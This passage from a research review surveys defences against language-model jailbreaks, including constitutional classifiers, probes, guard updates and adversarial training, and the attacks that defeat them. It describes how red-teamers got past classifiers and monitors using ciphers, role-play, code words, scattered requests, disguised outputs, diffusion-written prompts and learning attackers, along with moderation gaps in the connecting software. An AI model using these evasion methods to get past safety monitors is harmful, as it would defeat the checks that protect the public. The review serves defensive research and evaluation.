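A guard has to judge what a text means to catch fluent jailbreaks, so later guards are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early open guard that classifies both prompts and answers.

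Anthropic's version starts from a list of rules in plain language, which the company calls a constitution. The example for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows explanations of school chemistry and household products, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other models translate this material, paraphrase it or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated red-teamer adds new attacks. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for people to collect examples.

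This data trains two classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt, including any attempt to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable on its own. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and stops the answer when its score crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and three successive scores would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer stops at the second token, even though the next score would have been lower. Training therefore shifts gradually from using each token's own score to using the highest score so far, which matches how the system behaves in use.

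In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful red-team attacks. What the models learned did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code, so the researchers turned to classifiers.

### Paying people to break the guard

Anthropic tested a prototype with a two-month bug bounty. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get all ten answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as answers from a model without safety training. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could see which of their answers had passed and try again.

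After an estimated 4,720 hours of work (range roughly 3,200 to 7,400), none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When graders required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant reached six across all their reports. In many of the best reports, participants had exploited the grading by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that earned points through length.

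Willison was disappointed that the contest set a universal jailbreak as its goal, because a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. If a process had ten steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps elsewhere, so it probably overstates the protection. A low chance of getting all ten answers also gives little protection where one answer is enough to do harm.

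The prototype was unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, but it allowed a direct comparison between a model's own training and a guard. On a sample of the bounty prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rates are low because many prompts had drifted away from the forbidden question. The guard still accounted for most of the protection, although people had written these attacks to get past it.

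Anthropic then built smaller classifiers for chemical weapons, with a longer list of allowed topics. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, although refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

The system did worse in a public trial in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and code words. The participants had an automatic grader that showed when they had succeeded, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic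 also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the trial did not test the updates that are supposed to be one of their main advantages.

### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier did not flag it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

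The new system replaces the separate classifiers with one that examines the answer alongside the prompt. A code word that looks innocent in the answer is easier to recognise next to the request that defined it. This exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a check that needs less compute in front of it. This first stage only selects exchanges for further checking, so it can flag many harmless ones without blocking them.

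In the final version, that first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. On a 27-billion-parameter model, it would need about one twenty-thousandth of the computation of a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The final score there gave a weight of 0.55 to the probe and 0.45 to a larger external classifier, and combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

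The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the old pair | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
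| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the older pair, the saving is about 29-fold, which is still enough to make running the classifiers much less expensive. Anthropic says they add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% rate in the 2025 study. The drop is about a third relative to the rate the 2026 study measured for the older pair.

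The gain in robustness is less certain than the savings. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. But high-risk jailbreaks were rare in every test. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce between three and four of them, and one or none would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

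The probe also makes the distinction between guards and white-box defences less clear, because it is a guard that reads the model's activations. A company that rents a model can't read these, so only someone with the weights can use the best guard for which Anthropic has published results. Anthropic argues that internal states are harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. This is plausible for an attacker who sees only text, but someone with the weights can easily shift those states, as embedding attacks show.

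### Updating a guard after release

Developers can also accept that attackers will find new jailbreaks, and focus on blocking each one quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies. They took one successful example of each and had a language model generate up to 1,000 variants that applied the same disguise to other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard 2 on the variants and on harmless conversations.

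The updated guard cut the success rate of the same strategies on new requests by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of modified strategies it had not seen, such as a different cipher, by a factor of more than 15. The average success rate was 12% when the guard trained on the original examples alone and 1.3% when it also trained on the variants. False refusals hardly rose, but the harmless prompts used to test for them came from the same collection as those used in training.

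This is the same basic remedy as in the past-tense experiment, except that the main model doesn't change. But someone still has to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can identify harmful answers after sending them, and warn that the method may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm. They also chose the modified strategies in advance, so the 15-fold figure doesn't show what would happen against an attacker who studied the updated guard.

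OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute went through a slower version of this cycle. From May 2025 the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the institute had access to unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the monitor models' written reasoning. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round of attacks.

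The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. It found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, both by hand and with automated attacks, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors and measure progress. Other failures came from the software connecting the monitors to the model. In some configurations, harmful material could enter or leave without passing through moderation. Anthropic's first bounty had exposed a similar fault, which let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

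By the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks for the full system, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for these tests. In normal use, those warnings would probably get an attacker banned, which would limit the number of tries unless the attacker could keep opening new accounts. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the work, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

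Developers also update guards that block too much. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to a weaker model, and its biology classifiers also diverted many ordinary questions about health and education. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these hand-overs by about 85%. This is good evidence that developers can change a guard quickly after release, but the size of the cut also shows how many requests the first version had diverted.

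### Guards learn from examples too

The main objection to classifiers is that a guard learns from a finite set of attacks, and attackers can invent others. Supporters of classifiers make the same objection to adversarial training. Synthetic data makes the set of attacks much larger but not complete. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DoubtProbe* that trying to cover more attacks also makes guards more likely to refuse harmless requests.

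DoubtProbe looks for signs that a prompt contains something hidden. One language model breaks the prompt into a structured summary, a second rebuilds the prompt from that summary alone, and a third compares the result with the original. An honest request should come back largely intact. If an attacker has hidden a harmful request inside a programming exercise, the summary may miss some of the hidden parts, and the rebuilt prompt will be vaguer than the original. DoubtProbe treats this mismatch as evidence of deception. A separate check judges the meaning of the original prompt, and the system blocks the request if it fails either test.

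DoubtProbe needs no access to the protected model, so anyone who rents a model could use it. Yin and colleagues compared it with older guards on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The overall attack success rate in the table is an average over nine sets of attacks, including the DAN role-play prompts.

| Defence | Overall attack success | Success of DAN prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
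| None | 23.7% | 42.8% | 0.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 1.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8% | 32.8% | 5.3% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 24.9% | 1.9% |

DoubtProbe clearly has the best balance here, but the table comes from its designers. SmoothLLM's 96.4% is far from the modest loss of quality in the original study, so the set-up probably explains part of the difference. DoubtProbe added only 5% to the response time because its checks run while the model is writing. That figure leaves out the computation for the extra models and comes from a handful of prompts.

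Fluent role-play was again the hardest attack to stop. A DAN prompt can state its request openly and change only the scenario in which the model is supposed to answer, so the summary may preserve all of it. Like perplexity filters, the structural check therefore helps most against attacks with an unusual form, but it recognises many more forms. When attackers could revise their prompts against the full system, the strongest of three methods succeeded on 22% of requests.

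### Chosen topics and open weights

Filters and classifiers can keep refusal rates low partly because they screen for only a few subjects. Anthropic's published results cover weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and a 0.05% refusal rate there is little evidence of how often a classifier would refuse if it tried to stop fraud, harassment and every other kind of harm. On subjects the classifier doesn't cover, only the model itself refuses requests.

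Computer security shows how hard it is to extend classifiers to a topic that many people work in. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic sorts security requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and Fable 5's classifiers block the first two groups. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, often at the owner's request. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the classifiers route detected security work to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs at about that model's level on it. This withholds the newer model's extra ability from legitimate users as well as attackers.

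Anthropic made a similar trade-off with Fable 5.1. In the model's system card, it says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at security tasks, and that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still intervene more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less severe ones. The company has also published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks by severity, which should make partial failures easier to report than in a contest judged only on whether a jailbreak is universal.

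None of this protects a model whose weights are public. A developer can publish a guard alongside the model, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the guard out. An outside guard works only while the developer, or another company that chooses to use it, controls access to the model. Fine-tuning can remove refusal training too, as Jain and colleagues observed, but that takes some effort.

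## Do white-box defences overfit to the attacks they were trained on?

White-box adversarial training is meant to protect a model even against attacks that nobody has written down. This protection can fail if an attacker runs a new search against the finished model or uses a kind of attack that the developer's search did not cover.

### One forbidden word

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the first possibility in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. To avoid arguing over what counts as harmful, they defined an unsafe answer as one containing the word "purple". ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make. The researchers then used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models to answer without it, and all three avoided the word on every new question.

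But with a GCG-optimised string attached to the question, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried adversarial training. They computed ten strings with GCG, added one at random to half of the training questions, and trained the models again. They then computed ten more strings against the earlier fine-tuned models, and the retrained models resisted all of them. Finally, they ran GCG against the retrained models. The table gives the share of test questions that the retrained models answered without the word.

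| Model | No attack | New strings computed against the earlier model | Strings computed against the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

The middle test alone would have suggested a perfect defence. The training did make attacks harder to find. Against the original Llama-IT, GCG found a working string of 20 tokens in 100 steps. After fine-tuning, it needed about 100 tokens and 500 steps, and after adversarial training, 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. The protection extended beyond the ten training strings, but it mainly covered attacks developed on the model's predecessor.

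This was a weak form of adversarial training because the researchers computed their strings only once, whereas R2D2 and CAT keep attacking the model as it changes. In the *MixAT* experiments, recomputing the attacks halved the share of requests on which an attacker could break the model. The Purple Problem shows that models overfit to a fixed batch of attacks, but not whether they also overfit when the attacks are recomputed as the model changes.

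### Training risk and population risk

Hu and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, argue that methods such as CAT deal with only one of two sources of error. Each prompt has a robust loss ℓ, the highest loss an attacker can cause by shifting that prompt within the allowed limits. The empirical robust risk is the average of this loss over the *n* examples in the training set. The population robust risk is the average over all the natural prompts that go with harmful answers, weighted by how common they are:

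R_emp = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

R_pop = E over (*x*, *y*) from *q̃* of ℓ(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a harmful answer and *q̃* is the distribution of such pairs in natural language. Developers can directly lower only the first risk, and they hope the second falls too.

Suppose that half of all harmful requests are direct, 30% are in the past tense and 20% are framed as fiction, but the training set contains only direct ones. After training, the robust loss is 0.1 on direct requests and 0.9 on the rest. The empirical risk is 0.1, while the population risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Better inner searches might cut the loss on direct requests to zero, but the population risk would still be 0.45. To reduce it much further, the developer would have to add new kinds of prompt to the training set.

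Hu and colleagues use the same distribution to distinguish two kinds of attack. A data-specific attack, such as a past-tense rewording, is a prompt that is likely under *q̃*, so it tends to draw a harmful answer from any model that learned from similar text. A model-specific attack is unlikely under *q̃* and works on one particular model but seldom on others. GCG strings are the standard example. The inner search of adversarial training removes model-specific weaknesses close to each training prompt, but a data-specific weakness may be far from any training prompt.

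The division is not entirely clear, because Hu and colleagues also class Best-of-N as model-specific. This attack sends randomly misspelt and recapitalised copies of a request until one works. It succeeded on 98% or 99% of requests to each of the two undefended models in their tests. A particular misspelling may work on only one model, but the method doesn't depend on one model's quirks.

### How much the bound guarantees

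The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to replace the fixed training set with prompts from a generator that imitates *q̃*. They prove that if the generator is good, the risk measured on its prompts, R_diff, is close to the population risk:

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2*M*ε

*M* is the largest size the loss can have. ε is the average total variation distance between the true distribution of prompts for a given harmful answer and the generator's distribution. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

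In the example above, a generator might produce 60% direct requests, 30% in the past tense and 10% fiction. The differences from the true shares are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so ε = 0.1. If the loss always lies between −1 and 1, then *M* = 1 and the two risks can differ by at most 0.2. If training on the generator's prompts leaves a loss of 0.1 on direct and past-tense requests and 0.5 on fiction, the measured risk is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.14, and the bound guarantees a population risk of at most 0.34. The true population risk is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.18. With ε = 0.5, the guaranteed limit would be 1.14, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

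Nobody knows what ε is for a real generator, because nobody can write down the true distribution of harmful prompts. Hu and colleagues assume a value without estimating one. Their proof also requires a loss with a fixed maximum. A developer could cap the loss, but they removed such caps in their experiments because the models became more robust without them. The bound also compares averages over whole distributions, whereas the training set was a small, unrepresentative sample of 16 prompts per harmful request, chosen because they worked best.

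A low average risk is also weaker protection than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect better coverage to help, but the experiments have to show how much.

### Prompts from a diffusion model

The generator is a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can predict an answer from a prompt but can't easily do the reverse. A diffusion model fills in blanks over several passes, in any order, so it can hold a harmful answer fixed and fill in a prompt that might have come before it.

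*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) first used this as an attack. The diffusion model had no access to the targets and no special training, and it wrote 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests. At least one prompt succeeded for 98% of the requests against a latent-trained Llama 3 8B, 100% against the circuit-breaker version and 88% against the MixAT version. GCG, computed separately against each model, succeeded for 20%, 8% and 1%. The diffusion model's prompts were about as predictable as ordinary questions, so a perplexity filter would probably miss them.

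Hu and colleagues turned the attack into a defence called Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT). For each of 100 harmful requests, they had a diffusion model write 1,000 prompts, tried these on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers. They then applied CAT's embedding attacks to those prompts instead of the original requests. The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 different requests. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered.

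| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
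| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The older defences had done well against GCG and badly against the diffusion prompts, and the number of tries explains only part of the difference. The diffusion attack had 1,024 tries per request and Best-of-N had 1,000, yet Best-of-N never broke the CAT model and the diffusion prompts broke it on 88% of requests. A further attack simply repeated the plain request 1,000 times and also failed against CAT every time. What the CAT model lacked was protection against differently worded requests. (PAIR had only 20 tries, so its low figures are less informative.)

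DAT's worst-case rate of 36% is less than half that of MixAT, the best of the older methods. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the gap was wider, with rates of 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fell short because it relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG. But MixAT also trains on persuasive rewordings, which seem data-specific by their definition, and this may be why it beat CAT and latent training. These rewordings use forty persuasion strategies, which fall far short of covering all of natural language.

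Coverage also mattered in a more direct test. With one diffusion prompt per request in the training set, the diffusion attack succeeded on 54% of test requests, and with 16 it succeeded on 22%. The choice of prompts mattered as much as the number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the attack still succeeded on 61% of requests, more than with a single effective prompt. So to close the gap, a developer needs varied text that works as an attack.

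DAT made the models considerably less helpful. The original Llama model answered 66% of the harmless requests, while the DAT and CAT versions each answered 46%. (The circuit-breaker model's 67% is not comparable, because that model's training data included XSTest.) On Qwen, DAT reduced the share from 75% to 46%, and CAT reduced it to 54%. Qwen also scored a few points lower on science questions after DAT. In the experiment with 1 to 16 prompts, helpfulness stayed at around 40%, so extra prompts added robustness without increasing over-refusal. However, the model already refused most of the harmless requests with one prompt.

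DAT's 32% against diffusion prompts is also its least surprising result, because the test prompts probably came from the same generator as the training prompts, although the harmful requests were different. Hu and colleagues list only one diffusion model, LLaDA, among those they used. R2D2 similarly had its best results against GCG because it was trained on that attack. The 32% figure shows that DAT generalised beyond its 1,600 training prompts, but not how it would handle natural prompts from a different source.

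### What gradients still contribute

Results in the same table are the best argument for keeping white-box training. Diffusion prompts broke a model trained on them without any embedding attacks on 23% of requests, a lower rate than for DAT, but Best-of-N broke it on 88% and GCG on 20%. Adding the embedding attacks cut the Best-of-N and GCG rates to 0% and 8%. Training on natural prompts and training on gradient attacks protect against different failures, so a model trained on only one remains vulnerable to the failures the other prevents.

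Other work confirms that white-box training protects against more than the exact attacks in the training set. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) trained models of several sizes against GCG and found that the protection carried over to BEAST, another attack that searches for tokens to add, and to stronger versions of GCG than those used in training. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. However, both attacks search for odd strings, so this only shows transfer between two model-specific attacks.

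*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on shifted embeddings helps a model resist attacks made of tokens, which had been unclear. Fu and Wang study a much simpler system, a linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt while an attacker alters the last few examples. They prove an upper limit on its error under attack, and the limit falls as the shifts in training get larger.

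The limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. If the largest singular value is 2, an input change of length 0.5 moves the embedding by at most 1, so training against every embedding shift of length 1 would cover every input change up to 0.5. Based on this, Fu and Wang added a penalty that keeps the singular values close to one another, which improved CAT's balance between robustness and usefulness on six real models.

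Their theory supports white-box training against attacks that stay within some distance of the training prompts. It does not cover rewording a request as a past-tense question or a piece of fiction, which may change most of the tokens at once. This limit fits the results of Hu and colleagues fairly well.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) makes a stronger claim for generalisation. It describes a defence that learns to select and rescale certain attention heads. The defended model rejected 97.2% of attacks on average when the harmful examples in its training set were all GCG attacks, 98.3% when they were all human-written jailbreaks, and 96.4% when they were all plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. Over-refusal was between 10% and 12% in each case. If these results hold up, the choice of training attacks hardly matters for this defence, so it has no obvious tendency to overfit to them.

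But a defence can have a low average attack success rate even when one attack usually works. CAT's average over GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, the repeated plain request and diffusion prompts is 21%, although one of the five succeeds 88% of the time. Ruling out overfitting requires a good result against the most effective attack available, even if it is of a kind the defence's designers had not considered.

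*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* proposes widening the inner search. The method drops the answer chosen in advance and looks for several shifts at once instead of one. It scores them by the nuclear norm of their effects on a later layer, which grows when the effects are large and when they differ. Two shifts with effects of length 1 score √2, or about 1.4, if the effects point in the same direction, and 2 if they are at right angles. The search therefore favours shifts that make the model misbehave in different ways. The paper places DAT among the methods that still aim at prepared answers, so by its account DAT widens the range of prompts but not the range of harmful behaviour.

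### An attacker that learns

The diffusion prompts in these tests came from a generator that didn't adapt to its target. In June 2026, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich described a method that does, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. IHO uses the same loop of attacker, target and judge as the automated attackers that developers train. The attacker is a diffusion model trained with DPO, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores the target's answers from 0 to 1. The attacker has access only to those answers.

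The researchers trained a separate attacker against each target on 60 harmful requests and then tested it on 40 new ones. Each attack had 512 tries per request, but GCG could not run against targets with an outside detector. An answer counted as harmful only if it scored above 0.8. Jailbreak-R1 is an ordinary language model that another group had trained to write jailbreaks. The last column shows results on the 40 new requests, and the other columns show results on the original 60.

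| Target | GCG | Jailbreak-R1 | Untrained diffusion attacker | IHO | IHO, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 72% | 58% | 73% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 13% | 32% | 62% | 72% |
| Latent | 10% | 22% | 17% | 55% | 45% |
| CAT | 2% | 42% | 12% | 57% | 53% |
| Circuit breakers with detector | – | 7% | 13% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 85% | 92% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen 7B with detector | – | 38% | 33% | 55% | 65% |

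The three defences cut GCG's success rate from 53% to between 0% and 10%, but they cut IHO's only from 73% to between 55% and 62%. This is strong evidence that tests with GCG had greatly overstated their robustness. Jailbreak-R1's 42% against CAT points the same way, and it matters because that attacker has nothing to do with diffusion models. A defence that stops GCG on 98% of requests failed on two in five when a trained attacker wrote in ordinary text. (The main text of the study describes the CAT model as a version of Llama 3, while its appendix lists a Llama 2 model, so the comparison with the undefended Llama 3 may not be exact for that row.)

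Adding PolyGuard, an outside detector that checks both prompts and answers, lowered IHO's success rate against circuit breakers from 62% to 35% on the training requests and from 72% to 57% on new ones. PolyGuard was more effective against the other attacks, none of which exceeded a 13% success rate on the training requests or 20% on the new ones. IHO could learn to get past the detector because it treats the model and the detector as a single target and needs no gradients from either.

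IHO also worked against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose developer runs an undisclosed content filter in front of it. With 128 tries per request, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5% of requests and the untrained diffusion attacker on 27.5%. An IHO attacker trained on GLM reached 85%, and one trained only on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 92.5%. The researchers suspect the second did better because Qwen is easier to break, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from. They had also planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming. The success rates do not reflect the suspensions that a real attacker would also face.

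Attackers trained against one robust model usually worked well against other robust models but poorly against weakly defended ones. Attackers trained against weakly defended models did poorly against robust ones. Even though circuit breakers, latent training and CAT change a model in quite different ways, this pattern suggests that they share some weaknesses, as the idea of data-specific weaknesses would predict. But an attacker that trains on its target can also exploit model-specific weaknesses, and Lüdke and colleagues say that the distinction between the two kinds needs more direct study.

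The same training also improved PAIR's attacker, an ordinary language model rather than a diffusion model, against every target except circuit breakers. Against circuit breakers, the attacker seems to have learned to make milder requests, which received small scores more often but rarely scored above 0.8.

### How many of the successes are real

That last result is a reason to be cautious about the judge's scores. An attacker trained on those scores may learn to raise them without getting more dangerous answers, and even an untrained attack can get false successes from the judge's mistakes if it has enough tries. If a judge wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless answers, 1,024 harmless answers will produce at least one false success about 87% of the time. Best-of-N scored zero against CAT, which shows that the judge was not making errors at that rate on that attack's answers. Those answers were probably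 plain refusals, though, which are easy to recognise.

The threshold makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, while Limbach and colleagues used 0.8 in their main results and also published the figures for 0.5.

| Target (training requests) | Untrained diffusion attacker, above 0.5 | Untrained diffusion attacker, above 0.8 | IHO, above 0.5 | IHO, above 0.8 |
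|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 83% | 32% | 100% | 62% |
| Latent | 80% | 17% | 100% | 55% |
| CAT | 68% | 12% | 100% | 57% |

The untrained diffusion attacker appears to have defeated all three defences by the lenient standard, much as Hu and colleagues reported, but CAT and latent training stopped it on more than four requests in five by the strict standard. The 88% and 94% in the DAT study are therefore best read as the share of requests for which a model gave some help. The share with seriously harmful answers was probably much lower. Limbach and colleagues also found a bug in the original code for the diffusion attack. Lüdke and colleagues have since fixed it, but Hu and colleagues may have run their tests before the fix.

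*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) checked some of these judgements by having human labellers review 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. The labellers considered a large share harmless, though the exact share is unclear because the paper's counts (1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless) contradict its percentages. Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. Best-of-N gained the most from false alarms because it generates so many answers. The audit covered only answers that one judge had already flagged, so it tests judges on hard cases and doesn't show that they are no better than chance in general. It also left out adversarially trained models. Answers from models with circuit breakers may be especially hard to judge, since they are often gibberish that still contains alarming words.

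Limbach and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they scored the attacks with another judge, the *HarmBench* classifier, which the attacker had not trained on. For new requests to the circuit-breaker model, the success rate under StrongREJECT had risen from 25% for the untrained attacker to 72% for IHO. Under the *HarmBench* classifier it rose only from 50% to 60%, so some of IHO's apparent progress was probably specific to the judge it trained on. Under the same classifier, the success rate rose from 33% to 53% against latent training and from 28% to 53% against CAT. These rates are still high for models that GCG could hardly break.

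In the second check, one researcher labelled up to 100 flagged answers for each pair of attack and target, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The check covered circuit breakers, Qwen and GLM. The largest error was for the untrained diffusion attacker against circuit breakers, where StrongREJECT gave a success rate of 36.7% and the human labels gave 11.7%. For the other pairs, the researchers estimated the share *p* of flagged answers that were truly harmful, then calculated the probability that a request with *K* flagged answers was a real success as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 30%, one flagged answer counts as 0.3 of a success, and ten for the same request count as 0.97.

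This correction lowered IHO's success rates, most of all against circuit breakers, but they stayed clearly above the untrained attacker's and remained high against GLM. The formula treats the judge's errors as independent. If the judge misreads every answer to a request in the same way, ten flagged answers are hardly better evidence than one, and the corrected rate will be too high.

IHO's success rates of 55% and 57% against the latent-trained and CAT models come only from automated judges, as no one labelled those models' answers by hand. The true rates may well be lower, but they would have to be at least five times lower to match GCG's, and the second judge's scores don't suggest an error that large.

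### The missing test

Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Dornbusch worked on both DAT and IHO, and Schwinn on CAT, the diffusion attack, DAT and the audit of judges. One of the defences they broke, CAT, was partly their own, which counts in their favour. Outside work also offers some support. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that people could break circuit breakers and similar defences far more often than automated attacks could, and *MixAT* showed that CAT was weak against persuasion. All the adversarially trained models in these studies have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold at the scale of leading commercial models.

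DAT is the obvious candidate for a defence that overfits less, but Limbach and colleagues did not include it among IHO's targets. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, from other universities, uses DAT as a baseline but does not include IHO or the untrained diffusion attack. It does include translated requests and requests disguised as code, which test DAT's coverage more fairly than more prompts from DAT's own generator would.

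DAT's performance against IHO is hard to predict. IHO's attacker starts from LLaDA, the diffusion model that wrote DAT's training prompts, so many of its early attempts would probably fail. But IHO is designed to move away from prompts that fail, and the retrained models in the Purple Problem had also resisted every string from the source they trained on. Hu and colleagues have published their models, so the experiment would be easy to run. For now, DAT's 36% is its failure rate against five attacks, the most successful of which probably used the generator that supplied DAT's training data.

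## Do attacks and defences transfer from one model to another?

A developer who replaces a model every few months would like to train the new one on the attacks that broke the old one. This works only if different models fail in similar ways, which would also help attackers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, search it for jailbreaks in private, and send only the finished prompts to a company's model. If models fail in different ways, attackers have to practise on the target itself, where the company can watch them and close their accounts. But old attacks are then poor training data, and the developer has to collect or compute fresh ones for each new model.

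A low transfer rate favours the attacker. Suppose an attacker prepares 100 prompts on an open model and each has an independent 3% chance of working on the target. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a developer trained the target on the same 100 prompts, about 97 of them would be prompts it already refuses.

### The 2023 claim of universality

Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, claimed that its strings were both universal and transferable. They searched for strings that would each work on 25 harmful requests and several open models at once, by adding up the gradients from all of them. The source models were two sizes of Vicuna and, for one of the strings, two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then added the strings to 388 other harmful requests and sent these to commercial models whose weights they could not see.

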